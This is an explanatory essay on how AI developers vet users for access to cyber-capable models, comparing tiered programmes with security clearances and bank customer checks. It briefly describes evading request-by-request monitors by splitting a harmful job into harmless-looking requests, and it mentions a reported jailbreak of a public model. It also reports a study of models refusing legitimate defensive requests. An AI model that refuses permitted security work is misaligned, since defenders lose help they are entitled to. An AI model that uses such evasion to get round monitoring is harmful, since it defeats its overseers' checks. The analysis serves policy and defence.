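# Deciding who may use AI models with dangerous cyber capabilities: what security clearances and bank customer checks can and cannot teach

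## Why access to some AI models depends on who is asking

A cyber-capable model is an AI model that can do skilled security work, such as finding flaws in software and writing exploits, the code that uses a flaw to break in. Attackers want this skill as much as defenders do. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading American AI developers, began to reserve the least restricted versions of these models for users they had approved, while the public got versions that refuse much of this work. This arrangement is called gated access. It relies on vetting, which means checking a person or organisation, before and during access, to decide whether to grant or continue it.

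Governments and banks have vetted people for much longer than AI companies have, so their systems are obvious places to look for criteria. A security clearance is a government's decision to trust a person with classified information. Customer due diligence (CDD) is the checks a bank must make on who its customer is, who controls the customer and what the account is for. "Know your customer" (KYC) is the looser everyday name, which AI companies already use for their own checks. How much of either system suits an AI model depends on what the vetting has to achieve.

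### The same request from an owner and an intruder

Security work is dual-use, meaning the same skill serves both defence and attack. The clearest example is the penetration test, a break-in that a system's owner has ordered. *CHECK penetration testing*, a page from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), defines it as an attempt to breach a system's security "using the same tools and techniques as an adversary might".

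Suppose someone gives a model the source code of a hospital's appointment system, points to a suspected flaw and asks for proof that it is exploitable. The hospital's own engineer has good reason to ask, because scanning tools can report more flaws than a small team can fix, and a working exploit shows which ones are urgent. An intruder who had stolen the code would send the same request, and the answer would give them most of what they need for an attack. The two cases differ in who is asking and whether the hospital has agreed, but the text of the request is no evidence of either, since anyone can claim to have permission. Misuse therefore means using a model for security work without authorisation from the owner of the affected system, or with intent to harm. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the shorter example of "find vulnerabilities in my code", a request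 that may lead to a patch or to a break-in.

Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four categories for the classifiers (separate AI systems that read the traffic and block what looks dangerous) on its general model Claude Fable 5. Ransomware is prohibited, whoever asks. Debugging and installing patches are benign. Scanning publicly reachable systems is low-risk dual use. Exploit development and penetration testing are high-risk dual use. Anthropic writes that in this last category the legitimate case differs from the harmful one only in context, meaning who does the work and under what authorisation. It therefore planned to block such work on Fable 5 until it had better ways to limit it to "known good actors". Vetting is an attempt to provide them.

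### Refusing content, limiting users, monitoring use

A developer can act on the content of a request, on the user who sends it, or on the pattern of use over time.

Refusing requests because of their content works well when the content settles the matter, as with ransomware, but in ambiguous cases it fails honest users. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 legitimate requests that student teams had sent to AI models while defending live systems against professional attackers in a US college competition. The three models, all from 2024, refused 12.2% of the requests overall and 43.8% of those about hardening a system against attack. They refused 21.8% of requests from students who said they were authorised, compared with 11.6% from students who did not. When the researchers removed the claims of authorisation and tried the same tasks again, the refusal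 rate fell to 13.7%.

The exact figures deserve little weight because those models are now old and, judging by the paper's own rates, only about 6% of requests can have included such a claim. The dilemma remains, though, because a model that accepts claims of authorisation is easy to fool, and one that treats them as a warning sign penalises honest users for explaining themselves.

There is still a serious case for judging requests by their content. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) showed that three leading models would refuse a request but comply when asked for the same actions under a different preamble. Because users can lie in the preamble, Linder and colleagues argue that a developer should ignore stated purpose and weigh the technical substance. Their framework considers how much of an attack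 the answer would complete, how much harm that attack could do, how much expertise the answer supplies, how much it would help a defender, and how often legitimate users ask for similar help. This would make refusals more consistent, but the rule would be based on the average sender of a request, so the hospital's engineer and the intruder would still get the same answer. Linder and colleagues concede that nobody can reliably read intent from a request alone, and they suggest more permissive rules for users who have passed stronger identity checks.

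When providers limit who can use a model, they can check evidence from outside the conversation, such as a passport or an employer's confirmation, which is harder to fake than a user's introduction in a prompt. These checks cause delays and reduce privacy, and some honest people will lack the right papers. An approved user could also turn to crime later.

Monitoring is the control that can catch such a change. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a survey of safety methods, lists what a monitor might examine: the request, the model's draft answer, the user's earlier conversations, other users' conversations and background information about the user. If the developer detects misuse, it can end the conversation or quietly switch the user to a weaker model. Judging requests one at a time is known to be weak against an attacker who splits one harmful job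 into many harmless-looking requests. A monitor that examines the whole history has some chance of catching this, but it may raise the alarm only after the attacker has the exploit. Monitoring also needs records, so Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) makes data retention a general condition of enrolment, with exemptions for some organisations.

The three controls support one another, and no developer relies on vetting alone. A developer can also reduce the number of people it has to vet by limiting direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) says the greatest risk comes from direct access, where a user can steer the model. A customer whose security product runs the model in the background and returns only a suggested patch cannot ask for an exploit, so whether that customer can be trusted matters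 much less.

### How user-based control was proposed

The idea of controlling who can use a model predates today's models with dangerous cyber capabilities. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) proposed that developers, instead of either publishing an AI system or keeping it secret, let people use it through controlled interactions. A model is a file that people can copy, but it is also a tool that a developer can let them use without giving them the file. Controlled interactions prevent harmful use and stop users from removing the restrictions by altering or copying the model. The proposed controls include vetting users, offering different tiers of access to different kinds of user, limiting the number of queries, monitoring use and withdrawing access. Nearly all of them work best when the model stays on the developer's own servers, because the developer can do little to monitor use or withdraw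 access once a user has downloaded the file.

Shevlane addressed the objection that structured access concentrates power in companies with a commercial interest in the outcome. Shevlane replied that governments or independent bodies could set the standards, and that publishing a model lets people use it but gives them no say in the common rules for its use. The point about publishing is fair, but the reply works as a defence of structured access only if someone other than the developer actually sets the rules.

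Proposals for bank-style checks came soon afterwards. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), a survey of expert opinion, proposed know-your-customer (KYC) screening, among other practices, before people could use powerful models. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recommended the same screening for researchers such as virologists, and revoking access for anyone who tried to jailbreak the model, or trick it past its safeguards.

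In April 2025 *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* developed the idea by dividing the review into two parts. To review the use case, the developer decides which purposes justify access, asks the applicant for a statement of intended use, and later compares the applicant's queries with that statement. To review the user, the developer follows the example of banks. It asks for government identification, checks lists of known terrorists and news coverage, and reads the applicant's past queries for signs of trouble. The division matters because an applicant can prove their identity and still lie about their purpose. The paper also describes two ways to restrict access. The developer can give approved users a separate, more capable model, or give everyone the same model and check permission only when someone tries to use a dangerous capability.

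A month later, Wybitul (2025) worked out a version of the permission check in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*. Experts sort a field's sensitive knowledge into categories and decide what verification each one requires. In the paper's biology example, basic knowledge stays open, protocols for the gene-editing tool CRISPR require an identity check, and details of viral surface proteins require a biosafety certificate. A classifier identifies the category of the model's answer. If the user lacks the required credential, the system can withhold the answer and show which verification is needed.

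Wybitul's strongest argument is for offering verification where the model would otherwise refuse to answer. This leaves honest users no worse off, because they can still accept the refusal, and safety need not suffer if the check is strict enough. Requiring verification for answers that used to be freely available, however, inconveniences every honest user who wants them. Wybitul estimates that even a crude system covering all questions about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries. That figure probably does not apply to security, where looking for flaws is part of ordinary programming. Software security also lacks a general licence comparable to a biosafety certificate, so the model's developer has to decide what counts as proof.

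### The programmes of 2026

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI applied the idea to security work in a pilot called Trusted Access for Cyber. Individuals who verified their identity would meet fewer refusals, and a small set of organisations could try more permissive models. Anthropic announced *Project Glasswing* (2026) on 7 April. The company did not plan to release its Claude Mythos Preview model generally, but it gave access to eleven named partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Within a few weeks the model had found thousands of flaws unknown to the software's developers, including one that had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years.

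A week later OpenAI announced that it would extend its own programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also added access tiers, levels of approval that determine which models a user may use and for which kinds of security work. Users in the highest tiers could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model with fewer restrictions. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described a shift from restricting what models do to verifying who gets them. OpenAI reasoned in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that risk depends on the user, the signals of trust around the user and the level of access, as well as on the model. It added that it did not think it practical or appropriate to decide centrally "who gets to defend themselves", although it still decides this indirectly by writing the criteria for access.

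Anthropic began by choosing partners and OpenAI by taking open applications, but their approaches have since become more similar. Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing in June, according to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). In October it opened a three-tier programme in which individuals may apply for the lowest tier, and it announced that Glasswing's members would move to the highest. OpenAI added Blue and Red tiers to its security project, Daybreak, in August, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*. OpenAI introduced the newest restricted model on 5 November in *GPT‑6 Cyber*, and at first gave access to a small number of approved customers, according to Shao's *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* (2026).

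### Five questions about an applicant

All these programmes promise access to legitimate defenders, which sounds like a single test. It is really five:

- Is the applicant who it says it is?
- Who controls the applicant?
- Is the applicant likely to misuse access?
- Can the applicant keep access from others?
- Does the applicant need access?

Answering one of these questions does little to answer the others. A passport and a live photograph may establish the name of the hospital's engineer, but they don't show what the engineer plans to do. If the applicant is a security firm, its registration may be genuine even though someone else funds and directs it. This is why it matters who the beneficial owner is, meaning the person who ultimately owns or controls the company.

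The likelihood of misuse is the hardest to judge, because it calls for a forecast. Much depends on the base rate, the share of all applicants who would misuse access. No company can observe this directly, since people who plan misuse do not announce it. If the base rate is very low, even a careful check may flag or refuse many honest applicants, called false positives, for each dangerous one it finds. The check's predictive value, the share of flagged applicants who would misuse access, can then be poor even if the check looks accurate in other respects.

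Even if the engineer is honest, an intruder who takes over the engineer's account gets all the access the engineer was trusted with, so the entry requirements also cover the security of accounts and devices. An applicant might also be genuine, independent, honest and careful, but have no work that requires writing exploits. Approving that applicant would create one more account worth stealing without improving defence.

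Security clearances and bank checks each address only some of these questions. Clearance officials mainly judge whether a person would betray or mishandle secrets. An agency or contractor has already put that person forward, so the need for access comes with the job. Banks concentrate on identity and ownership, then watch the account for signs of crime. They ask what an account is for but seldom whether the customer should have one, and the bank itself is largely responsible for keeping thieves out of the account. An AI company has to consider all five questions, often about a stranger who has applied through a web page. Anthropic aims to answer applications for its lowest tier within two days.

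## What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of applicants

At its lowest tier, Anthropic mainly asks for a passport, a photograph and an entry in a company register, which can be checked within two days. For higher tiers it also requires proof of professional work, and reviews take weeks. OpenAI runs a similar programme, Daybreak, but divides it by model as well as by type of work. Both companies change their rules often. In early October 2026, Anthropic aimed to answer every applicant within seven business days; it now has a separate target for most kinds of application and none for its top tier.

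### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's general models block most security work, according to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). The programme relaxes those blocks for approved users. Every tier includes the same models, up to Claude Mythos 5.2, but the tiers differ in which kinds of work the safeguards allow.

The lowest tier, Defense Access, covers work such as responding to break-ins, analysing malware and confirming that a suspected flaw is real. Organisations can apply, and so can individuals, including independent researchers and bug bounty hunters, who earn rewards by reporting flaws to companies that invite them to look. Red Team Access adds penetration testing and exploit development. Only organisations can apply, and they must be penetration testing firms or have their own red team, a group whose core work is carrying out authorised attacks. Specialized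 Access is for the few teams that test systems such as power grids or interbank transfers. Running critical infrastructure is not enough to qualify.

The hospital engineer who wants proof that a flaw is exploitable doesn't fit clearly into either of the first two tiers. Defense Access covers validating a flaw and Red Team Access covers developing an exploit, but a working exploit is often the most convincing way to validate a flaw.

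Anthropic sets no default limit on users for Defense Access, but allows up to 75 for Red Team Access and 25 for Specialized Access. On its developer platform, every administrator counts towards the limit, and an organisation that exceeds it loses access in all its workspaces until it is back within the limit. Anthropic bans some activities in every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data.

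### Applying for Defense Access

An organisation applies once, through an administrator, from the account in which it will use the model. Anthropic has hired an outside company, Persona, to run the identity checks. The person applying must have an original government photo ID in hand and may have to take a live selfie, according to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*. Photocopies, digital IDs and employee badges do not count. The organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number.

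The applicant then describes its security work and accepts the terms. An organisation must also formally state that it uses multi-factor authentication (a login that needs a second proof besides the password) and that it replaces its API keys (the codes that let software use the model) at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic will require authentication that resists phishing (fake login pages and similar tricks) and will stop accepting long-lived keys.

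Defense Access has no fixed requirement for a certificate, a client or an employer's reference. Anthropic says that links to independent sources, such as a public registry, speed up the review, and that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. But someone with a genuine passport and a believable account of their bug hunting could meet every published requirement.

After approval, an administrator in a larger organisation must assign access to particular roles or workspaces, while on the smaller Team plan access starts automatically for every user. Either way, the published identity check covers the person who applied, and the organisation decides which colleagues get access. For the two higher tiers, the organisation may add only people from the team named in its application. An application for an in-house team gives the team's name, its leader and an approximate headcount,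 so Anthropic may never learn the names of most of the people who use the model.

### Proof of work for the higher tiers

For Red Team Access an organisation attests to a longer list of controls. It must have phishing-resistant authentication, accounts on its own internet domain, devices under its control, limits on outgoing network traffic, and background checks. Anthropic also asks for evidence, which depends on the kind of applicant:

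- An established security firm needs one proof in its own name. It can be a recent credit in CVE, the public catalogue of known software flaws, or authority to assign CVE numbers. Full membership of FIRST, an international forum of incident response teams, also counts, as does an accreditation such as Britain's CHECK.
- A smaller testing firm with none of these needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, and at least two testers with offensive security certifications. It also needs a redacted contract document, test report or client reference from the past 12 months.
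- An in-house red team shows that its organisation has a security programme, for instance through a current certificate under the ISO/IEC 27001 security standard. It describes the team and confirms that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It then adds certifications, published work or a redacted test report.
- A government red team provides the same evidence without the proof of a security programme.

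Meeting the list does not guarantee approval. The alternatives are also uneven, since one recent CVE credit exempts a firm from having to show that it has existed for a year and has had a client. A credit is probably easier to earn than it was two years ago, and so weaker evidence of an established practice, because Anthropic's general models can already help users find flaws in their own source code and models like Mythos have found thousands of flaws.

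Applicants for Specialized Access must show that they have authority to test such critical systems and explain what they cannot do with Red Team Access. They also attest to two more controls, single sign-on (one centrally managed login for all services) and managed devices with malware protection. Anthropic reviews every application "in depth in collaboration with the US government" and sets no target time for the review. It doesn't name the agency or say whether the government can veto an applicant. Members of Project Glasswing, whom Anthropic and its partners chose by other means, move into this tier without a new review for current models.

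### OpenAI's two tiers and its separate model approval

OpenAI's lower tier, Daybreak Blue, has much the same scope as Defense Access. The higher tier, Daybreak Red, is for advanced, authorised testing and research into flaws. Anthropic gives every tier the same models, but OpenAI's tiers also differ in which models refuse less. Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol have relaxed safeguards only for Red users. Red users also get access to a specialised model, GPT-5.6 Cyber. Its successor, GPT-6 Cyber, requires a further approval that only Red organisations can get.

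The tiers can differ widely in what they allow. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), published when the company launched the tiers in August, gave results from an internal test of advanced requests, such as chaining exploits together or bypassing a login. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with standard safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.6 Cyber, available through Red, completed 95.0%. One published example asked for a tool that gets round a Mac's password prompts and decrypts Chrome's stored cookies. Someone stealing login sessions would also want such a tool. GPT-5.6 Cyber complied, and the other models refused.

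OpenAI designed the test behind these figures around the hardest requests, so it measures little of the ordinary defensive work that Blue exists for. The figures do show that careful vetting matters most for Red. In August, mistakenly approving an attacker for Red removed nearly every refusal, while mistakenly approving one for Blue gave them almost no extra help with advanced attacks.

Individuals can apply only for Blue. In August OpenAI said both tiers were open to approved individuals, but it now reserves Red for businesses, though some individuals have it as an exception.

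### How OpenAI checks people and companies

An individual must be at least 18, have a paid plan, and secure the account before the identity check can begin. OpenAI requires a setting called Advanced Account Security and at least one hardware security key, a small device holding a login credential that can't be copied elsewhere. A passkey stored on a phone does not count. During registration, OpenAI reads signed information from the key to confirm its model, and currently rejects two models from one manufacturer. OpenAI first told existing users to comply by 1 September 2026 and later gave the deadline as 1 October.

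The identity check also goes through Persona. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that the check combines a government ID, KYC checks and other signals, such as the health of the user's device. Users who later turn off the security setting can lose their approval. To get it back, they must repeat the identity check and apply again.

An organisation first fills in a form about its work and the account it plans to use. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes the steps that follow. Persona emails the organisation's contact to carry out a "Know Your Business" check, the company version of KYC. OpenAI then checks eligibility and suitability itself, and tells the organisation which tier, models and users it has approved. An administrator must turn on access for those users or for a particular project. Anyone working through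 a ChatGPT login must also turn on a setting before making a request, so the standard safeguards apply by default.

Red organisations have to use single sign-on. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI also, by default, accepts requests from software only if they come from approved network addresses. A stolen key would then be useless unless the thief had also broken into the organisation's network.

OpenAI considers identity and trust verification, risk, the intended use, and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. It says buying its products does not guarantee access. The contract adds some pressure to be truthful. In an earlier version of the application form, OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Cyber*, the customer warrants that its answers are true, promises to report changes, and agrees to cover claims by third parties if someone uses its credentials in breach of the terms.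 The usual limits on the customer's liability do not apply. A bank or a hospital group has good reason to take such a clause seriously, unlike a shell company with no assets.

### Clients, records and countries

Many of the people with the best case for access work for clients, which complicates both programmes. A penetration testing firm that is granted Red Team Access by Anthropic may use it only on its own systems until it gets a second approval for each service it sells. Usually the firm's staff run the model, review the results and hand over a finished report, and the client never prompts the model or sees its raw output. Anthropic also accepts applications for defensive products whose users cannot direct the model, but not yet for products that let customers prompt it themselves.

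OpenAI bars Daybreak users from passing access to customers or building it into products. It also excludes security services offered to others, and sends organisations that want to serve customers to a separate partner programme. These limits keep the number of people using the model small. They also mean that even a thoroughly vetted firm cannot use Daybreak to serve customers on that approval alone, though that work may be why it applied.

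The companies differ more on records. Anthropic requires most members to accept data retention and, by default, to allow human review of what its automated monitors flag. It excuses organisations from retention only if they already have an exemption for its most capable models, and only for internal use. Anthropic is preparing a system that would let eligible organisations keep the records in cloud storage they control. OpenAI treats retention separately, so approval neither grants nor cancels an exemption. To use GPT-6 Cyber, a project with an exemption must generally set up an additional safeguard, Private Safety Processing.

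Location matters too, though neither company explains in detail how. OpenAI says it cannot approve accounts in regions where Daybreak isn't available. Its earlier contract terms also forbade using the programme to assist sanctioned entities. In early October Anthropic published a fuller account of why it might refuse an organisation. It considered the applicant's legal environment and the risk that someone might divert the capabilities or compel the applicant to give access. It was also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, because they might pass the capabilities on. Anthropic has since removed this list from its programme page, but it may well still apply the criteria.

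### What the companies check and what they take on trust

The table sets the requirements of both programmes against the five questions about an applicant.

| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI | Strength of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the applicant who it says it is? | Photo ID, possible selfie, business registration details | Photo ID, KYC and device signals for individuals; Know Your Business check for organisations | Verified through Persona |
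| Who controls the applicant? | Business registration; in October also the risk of compelled access | Know Your Business check; internal eligibility review | Some verification; no published test of ownership |
| Is the applicant likely to misuse access? | Description of work; employer's background checks in the two higher tiers | Stated use; internal suitability checks | Mostly attested or undisclosed; monitoring follows approval |
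| Can the applicant keep access from others? | Authentication rules, seat limits, controls on devices and networks | Hardware key for individuals; single sign-on for Red; address list for GPT-6 Cyber | Software enforces some rules; applicants attest to others |
| Does the applicant need access? | Description of work for Defense; evidence of testing work for Red Team; unmet need for Specialized | Intended use; ability to strengthen cybersecurity | Documents at Anthropic's higher tiers; otherwise largely the applicant's account |

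The firmest checks concern names and accounts. OpenAI's test of a hardware key is pass-or-fail, and Anthropic keeps a workspace on its developer platform inactive until the settings meet the tier's requirements. Neither check depends on the applicant's honesty. But when an organisation attests that it controls its staff's devices, Anthropic relies on the organisation's word, with grounds to remove the organisation if the statement proves false.

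The background checks belong to this weaker group, even though they are the requirement closest to a security clearance. The employer carries them out, and Anthropic accepts its attestation. This is sensible for a large bank that already screens its security staff, since Anthropic would learn little by repeating the checks. It offers much less protection if the employer is dishonest, because Anthropic is then relying on the word of the organization it most needs to check.

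In their published instructions, neither company asks applicants to name their beneficial owners. OpenAI's Know Your Business check may cover them, as such checks often do in banking, but OpenAI doesn't say so.

Both companies also require users to have the system owner's permission, which separates the hospital's engineer from the intruder, but they largely take it on trust. An in-house red team applying to Anthropic only has to confirm that someone approves each test. A smaller firm's redacted contract can show that one client agreed to one past job. Users don't have to show the owner's consent when they ask the model to attack a particular system, so the approval covers the user rather than the job. Requiring proof of consent every time would slow down honest testers, and dishonest ones could forge it.

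### Professional standing and trustworthiness

Most of the evidence applicants give for Red Team Access shows that they are good at security work. Certifications in offensive security show that testers know how to break into systems, and a conference talk shows that other professionals know of the team's work. This evidence helps show that an applicant needs a tool that writes exploits, because someone with no record of testing has a weaker case for one. It does not show whether the applicant will misuse the tool, and a skilled attacker could do more damage with it than a beginner.

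Professional standing is some evidence of how an applicant will behave. A person with a CVE credit has usually had at least one flaw made public that they might have sold to a criminal. A firm with an accreditation and regular clients has something to lose if it turns to crime. Requiring a company to have been registered for a year makes it harder to set one up and apply immediately, though it will not stop an applicant who waits or takes over an existing business. All of this evidence is indirect, and the requirements favour people with formal careers. An excellent self-taught researcher who works alone can apply to either company only for the lowest tier, whatever their record.

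### What neither company publishes

Both companies describe the factors they consider, but not how much each one counts. Applicants cannot tell whether a strong record makes up for an unusual employer, or what would convince OpenAI that someone can strengthen cybersecurity. Anthropic lets refused applicants reapply after seven days. OpenAI's support staff will not explain the checks behind a failed verification.

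The programmes' public pages also give no figures for how many applicants each company refuses or how many approved users it later catches misusing the models. Without these figures, outsiders cannot tell how selective the vetting is or whether it works. Even the second figure would not include users whose misuse went undetected. In *Request Daybreak Access*, OpenAI says only that it does not expect these measures to prevent all misuse and that they reduce the risk in combination with its other safeguards.

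In the one failure on record, OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process, removed access from the individual Blue accounts affected, and apologised. It invited those users to apply again under the current rules. OpenAI has not said how many accounts were involved, or whether the fault had let through people who should have failed verification.

The lack of figures also matters commercially. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that access to the best models has become a competitive advantage in the security industry, alongside talent and data. A firm that waits weeks for an answer may lose business to a rival that already has access, and neither firm can check whether the AI company applied the same standard to both.

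## Choosing users by importance, nationality or government list

Anthropic and OpenAI ask applicants about their work and look for signs of good standing. In 2026 Anthropic and the US government also chose users by criteria that have little to do with trustworthiness. They picked organisations because a break-in there would hurt many people, barred users because of their nationality, and admitted those named on a list. These criteria can override the vetting, even though a dishonest user could meet any of them. In June an order about nationality cut off every user of Anthropic's two newest models, including those the company had already approved.

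### Organisations whose failure would hurt millions

Anthropic chose the members of Project Glasswing mainly for their importance. When it expanded the project in June, it said a successful attack on any member's code could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most members a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. According to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*, the new invitees came from more than 15 countries and included power, water and telecoms companies and healthcare providers. Each still had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access.

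The reasoning is sound for widely used software. A flaw in an operating system exists on every computer that runs it, and the developer can write one repair for all of them, so one approved user can protect millions of people who never use the model. A single hospital would fall far short of 100 million. The company that makes its appointment system might qualify if enough hospitals use it, but the hospital's own engineer would have to wait for that company to find the flaw.

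Ee and Kraprayoon (2026), in *Beyond Glasswing*, recall that they had described a similar arrangement a year earlier, in a report on what they called differential access. The term means shaping access to AI so that defenders gain more from it than attackers do. The 2025 report rates defenders on two scales. Criticality is how much other people depend on the organisation. Maturity is how well it protects itself and how readily it can put AI tools to use. Three kinds of defender deserve priority:

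- **Keystone defenders** rate high on both scales. Examples are Apple, Microsoft, the large cloud companies and government cybersecurity agencies.
- **Low-maturity critical actors** run services that people cannot do without, but lack the staff or skills to adopt the tools. Many energy, water and transport operators are in this position.
- **Force multipliers** are less critical themselves but can find and fix flaws that affect everyone. Independent security researchers are the main example.

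Keystone defenders and low-maturity critical actors come first, and force multipliers after them. How much access anyone gets depends on how dangerous the model is. The report recommends promoting access to lower-risk models, for example by publishing them or subsidising their use; managing access to riskier ones through tiers and identity checks; and denying access to the most dangerous by default, with only a few chosen defenders admitted. The developer rates each of a model's skills from 0 (none) to 6 (that of a well-resourced state), and the highest rating determines which approach applies. Project Glasswing began close to denial by default, and the programmes that now take applications are closer to managed access.

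The two scales can conflict. The report recommends that every defender with advanced access have at least moderate security, a way of monitoring how staff use the model, and no history of malicious behaviour or major regulatory violations. A water company with three IT staff may need help more than almost anyone and still be unable to stop a stolen password from leading to disaster. The report suggests that a government or developer could keep the model and do the testing for such organisations, which would then get the findings without holding an account that attackers could steal.

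An organisation's importance is good evidence that it needs access, but almost no evidence of how its employees will behave. A keystone defender has thousands of employees and attracts foreign spies. Importance also doesn't show who might have influence over the organisation. A test of importance would select a national telecoms company, for example, whatever its foreign links. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) says US officials worried that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly with a South Korean telecoms provider in mind.

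### The order against foreign nationals

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026, using the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5 but with safeguards that blocked the riskiest uses. Three days later Amazon warned senior White House officials of a jailbreak, according to the Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026). That afternoon Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department barring any foreign national, including Anthropic employees, from accessing either model, inside or outside the United States.

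The department used export controls, the rules on which goods and technology may go abroad. These rules already treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country. According to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, the department had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. It also counted using a model over the internet as an export, although it had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not one. And it required a licence for every foreigner, including Canadians, even though it relied partly on a rule about military intelligence in particular countries such as China and Russia.

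Anthropic had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", it wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), and the order took effect immediately. It therefore switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether there had been any danger. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. It said the demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without any trick. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to problems with the release, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

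Whoever was right, nationality was a poor basis for restricting access. A jailbreak works for anyone who knows it, so if Fable's safeguards had failed, an American criminal could have exploited the failure as easily as a foreign one. The best defence of the order is that foreign intelligence services are among the most dangerous possible users, and that the department could use export law the same day. That might justify a short emergency measure, but it does not make citizenship a useful criterion for approving people.

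The department soon stopped relying on nationality. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to more than 100 US institutions named in an annex to a second letter. The exemption covered foreign employees of those institutions and of Anthropic. Access now depended on the employer, so a French engineer at a listed American company could use the model while an American at an unlisted one still could not. Many of Anthropic's users abroad did not know when they would get access again, and the letter did not cover Fable 5. Lutnick also reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

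On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day. By then a customer with employees in Canada had sued to overturn the original order, arguing that it went beyond the government's legal powers.

A similar order would probably have much the same effect today. Anthropic now checks the identity of the person who applies for its security programme, but a driving licence often doesn't show citizenship, and the company may never learn the names of that person's colleagues. To enforce a nationality rule, it would have to check every user's citizenship or rely on employers to do so.

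### Screening for foreign contacts

Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* recommends an older alternative, taken from the US rules on arms exports, for the employees of AI companies. Under these rules, nationality alone does not bar someone from controlled military technology. An employer can rely on a security clearance from the government of the country where it is based, or it can screen the person for "substantive contacts" with certain countries. Such contacts include regular travel to those countries, continuing contact with their agents or citizens, and business or financial ties. Officials who decide on security clearances weigh foreign influence in a similar way.

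The article proposes more thorough screening for people who could do more harm. Most employees would need only a check of their immigration status and of government lists. Those who use unreleased models or test them for dangerous cyber skills would undergo a full review of their contacts. The few who could copy the model or disable its safeguards would face something closer to a clearance investigation. The article warns that a blanket ban could do harm, because about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad.

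Checking for foreign ties is a better test than nationality because it looks for ways a foreign government might put pressure on someone. But the result still partly depends on nationality. A researcher who grew up in China and telephones her parents every week has continuing contacts there, however loyal she is to her employer, while an American-born colleague will usually have none. Screening lets an employer judge how strong the ties are, but she still has more to explain than her colleague does. The arms rules are also stricter than their main principle suggests, because the government's policy is to refuse licences for Chinese nationals. The article accepts that AI companies may have to keep such employees away from some weapons-related tests.

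Applying the idea to customers would be harder. An AI company can give its own staff a detailed questionnaire and keep checking the answers, although Californian law entitles employees to request some of the reports that outside investigators write about them. For a customer's staff, the AI company would have to accept the customer's word that it had screened them, as Anthropic already does for background checks. For an individual who applies through a web page, it would have to rely mostly on the applicant's own account of their travel and contacts. Honest applicants would disclose their foreign ties, but a spy would leave them out, and a criminal with no such ties would pass without lying.

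### "Trusted partners" without a definition

Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order directed officials to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models", meaning models whose cyber capabilities exceed a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests. A developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and can work with the government to choose those partners.

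The order says that early access for these partners is meant to promote secure innovation and strengthen the protection of critical infrastructure. It doesn't say what makes a partner trusted, whether an organisation can apply, or what an organisation can do if the government leaves it out. A closing clause, common in executive orders, says that the order gives nobody any rights they can enforce against the government. Another section tells officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to security tools, including these models "where appropriate". These organisations are very different from Glasswing's first members, and the order doesn't say how to weigh their claims against those of a large software company.

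OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 on 26 June gave an early idea of how this might work. The government asked the company to begin with a limited preview, and OpenAI gave access to "a small group of trusted partners whose participation has been shared with the ...". Semafor called these partners government-approved, but OpenAI said only that the government had been told who was taking part, which leaves open who chose them. The administration cleared the model for a broad launch on 8 July.

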